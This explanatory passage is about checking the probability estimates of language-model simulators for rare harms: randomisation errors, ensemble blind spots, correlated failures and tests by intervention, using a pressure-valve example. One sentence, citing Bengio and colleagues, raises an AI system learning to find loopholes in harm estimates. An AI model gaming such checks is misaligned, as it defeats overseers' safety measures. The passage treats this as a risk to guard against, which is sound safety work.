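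*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that leading models also depart from the probabilities they are told to use. In one test, models made ten decisions in a row, could see their earlier choices, and were told to choose each of two actions half the time. Five of them chose a given action 49% to 55% of the time, close to the target. But they switched actions between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, whereas independent random choices would switch half the time.

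A language model that switches between two options too often can badly distort the probabilities of rare events. If the options are equally likely and the choices are independent, the probability of making the same choice ten times in a row is one in 512, but if the model switches 90% of the time, it is one in a billion. An engineer who wants to simulate events with a language model should therefore have the model state each probability and let ordinary software draw the random number.

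Another check is whether the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to one. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tests this in simulated discussions between language models. For rare harms, the answers need many decimal places. If a model gives an explosion a probability of 10⁻⁸ and no explosion a probability of 0.9999, the total is only 0.01% short of one, but the second answer implies an explosion probability of 10⁻⁴, ten thousand times the first.

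### Which checks bring in outside information?

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same data, usually from different random starting points. Disagreement between them is a useful warning that the data do not determine the answer. But the random starting points add no information about the world, so the models can all miss something that the data leave out. For Hurricane Lee, the five weather networks trained without strong tropical cyclones all forecast a storm that was too weak. An ensemble's estimates might range from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ when the real probability is 10⁻⁵. The spread would suggest that the estimates are off by a factor of two, when they are actually off by a factor of about a thousand.

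A simulator that another team builds from different data and equations adds that team's knowledge. How much this helps depends on why simulators miss hazards. Suppose each of two simulators has a 10% chance of missing a serious hazard. If the misses are independent, both simulators miss the hazard 1% of the time. But if half of each simulator's misses are hazards that no expert knows about, both miss the hazard about 5.3% of the time, and even with ten simulators, the chance that all of them miss it would be at least 5%.

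Separate teams also tend to make mistakes in the same places. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Language models from different companies may be even less independent, because they learn from much of the same public text. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that Scientist AI's predictions should be combined with independent verification and operational controls. Some of those controls, such as a mechanical relief valve, can limit the damage even when every simulator is wrong.

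Testing the model on held-out data, meaning real outcomes not used in its training, provides evidence from outside the model. There are rarely enough outcomes to check one tiny probability, so a tester might pool many different predictions. If a model gives a million statements a probability of one in a million each, about one should turn out to be true. But pooling checks only the average. Suppose 1% of the statements really have a probability of one in 10,000 and the rest are practically impossible. The average is still about one in a million, so the model passes even though it underestimates the real dangers by a factor of 100.

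Held-out data can also share errors with the training data. Bengio and colleagues (2024) compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit equally well, so more data can't distinguish them. If the recording system later fails, the theory that predicts records will fit the data better, even though it is wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to ensure that the AI system proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the harm estimates. Ordinary held-out questions would contain few such loopholes, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for the actions a system might select.

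Interventions can reveal errors that don't show up in records of past behaviour. Suppose the plant's operators raise the pressure only after inspecting the valve. The records then show no explosions, but the risk is greater if an AI system raises the pressure without an inspection. The 2026 predictor has to predict what would happen if someone deliberately took an action. But its predictions still come from the model, which may get the risk wrong if the training data don't mention the inspections.

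A real intervention does bring in new evidence. If engineers raise the pressure 44 times in a remote test plant without an explosion, the valve theory's weight falls about a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 10⁻⁵, because under that theory each trial has only a 0.9 probability of being safe. Another theory with a weight of 0.1 and an explosion probability of 0.001 would contribute the same 10⁻⁴ to the harm estimate, but reducing its weight a hundredfold would take about 4,600 safe trials. The results would also be misleading if the test plant had newer valves than the real one.

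The world model's simulations can help engineers find a safer experiment. Suppose that in runs under the valve theory, 90% of the valves that stick at high pressure already move slowly at normal pressure, while the other theories predict slow movement in only 1% of valves. Engineers can then test valves from the real plant at normal pressure, without risking an explosion. Each valve that moves normally reduces the valve theory's weight about tenfold, so two would reduce it as much as the 44 trials at high pressure. If the valves move slowly, the theory's weight rises and the engineers know to replace them before raising the pressure.
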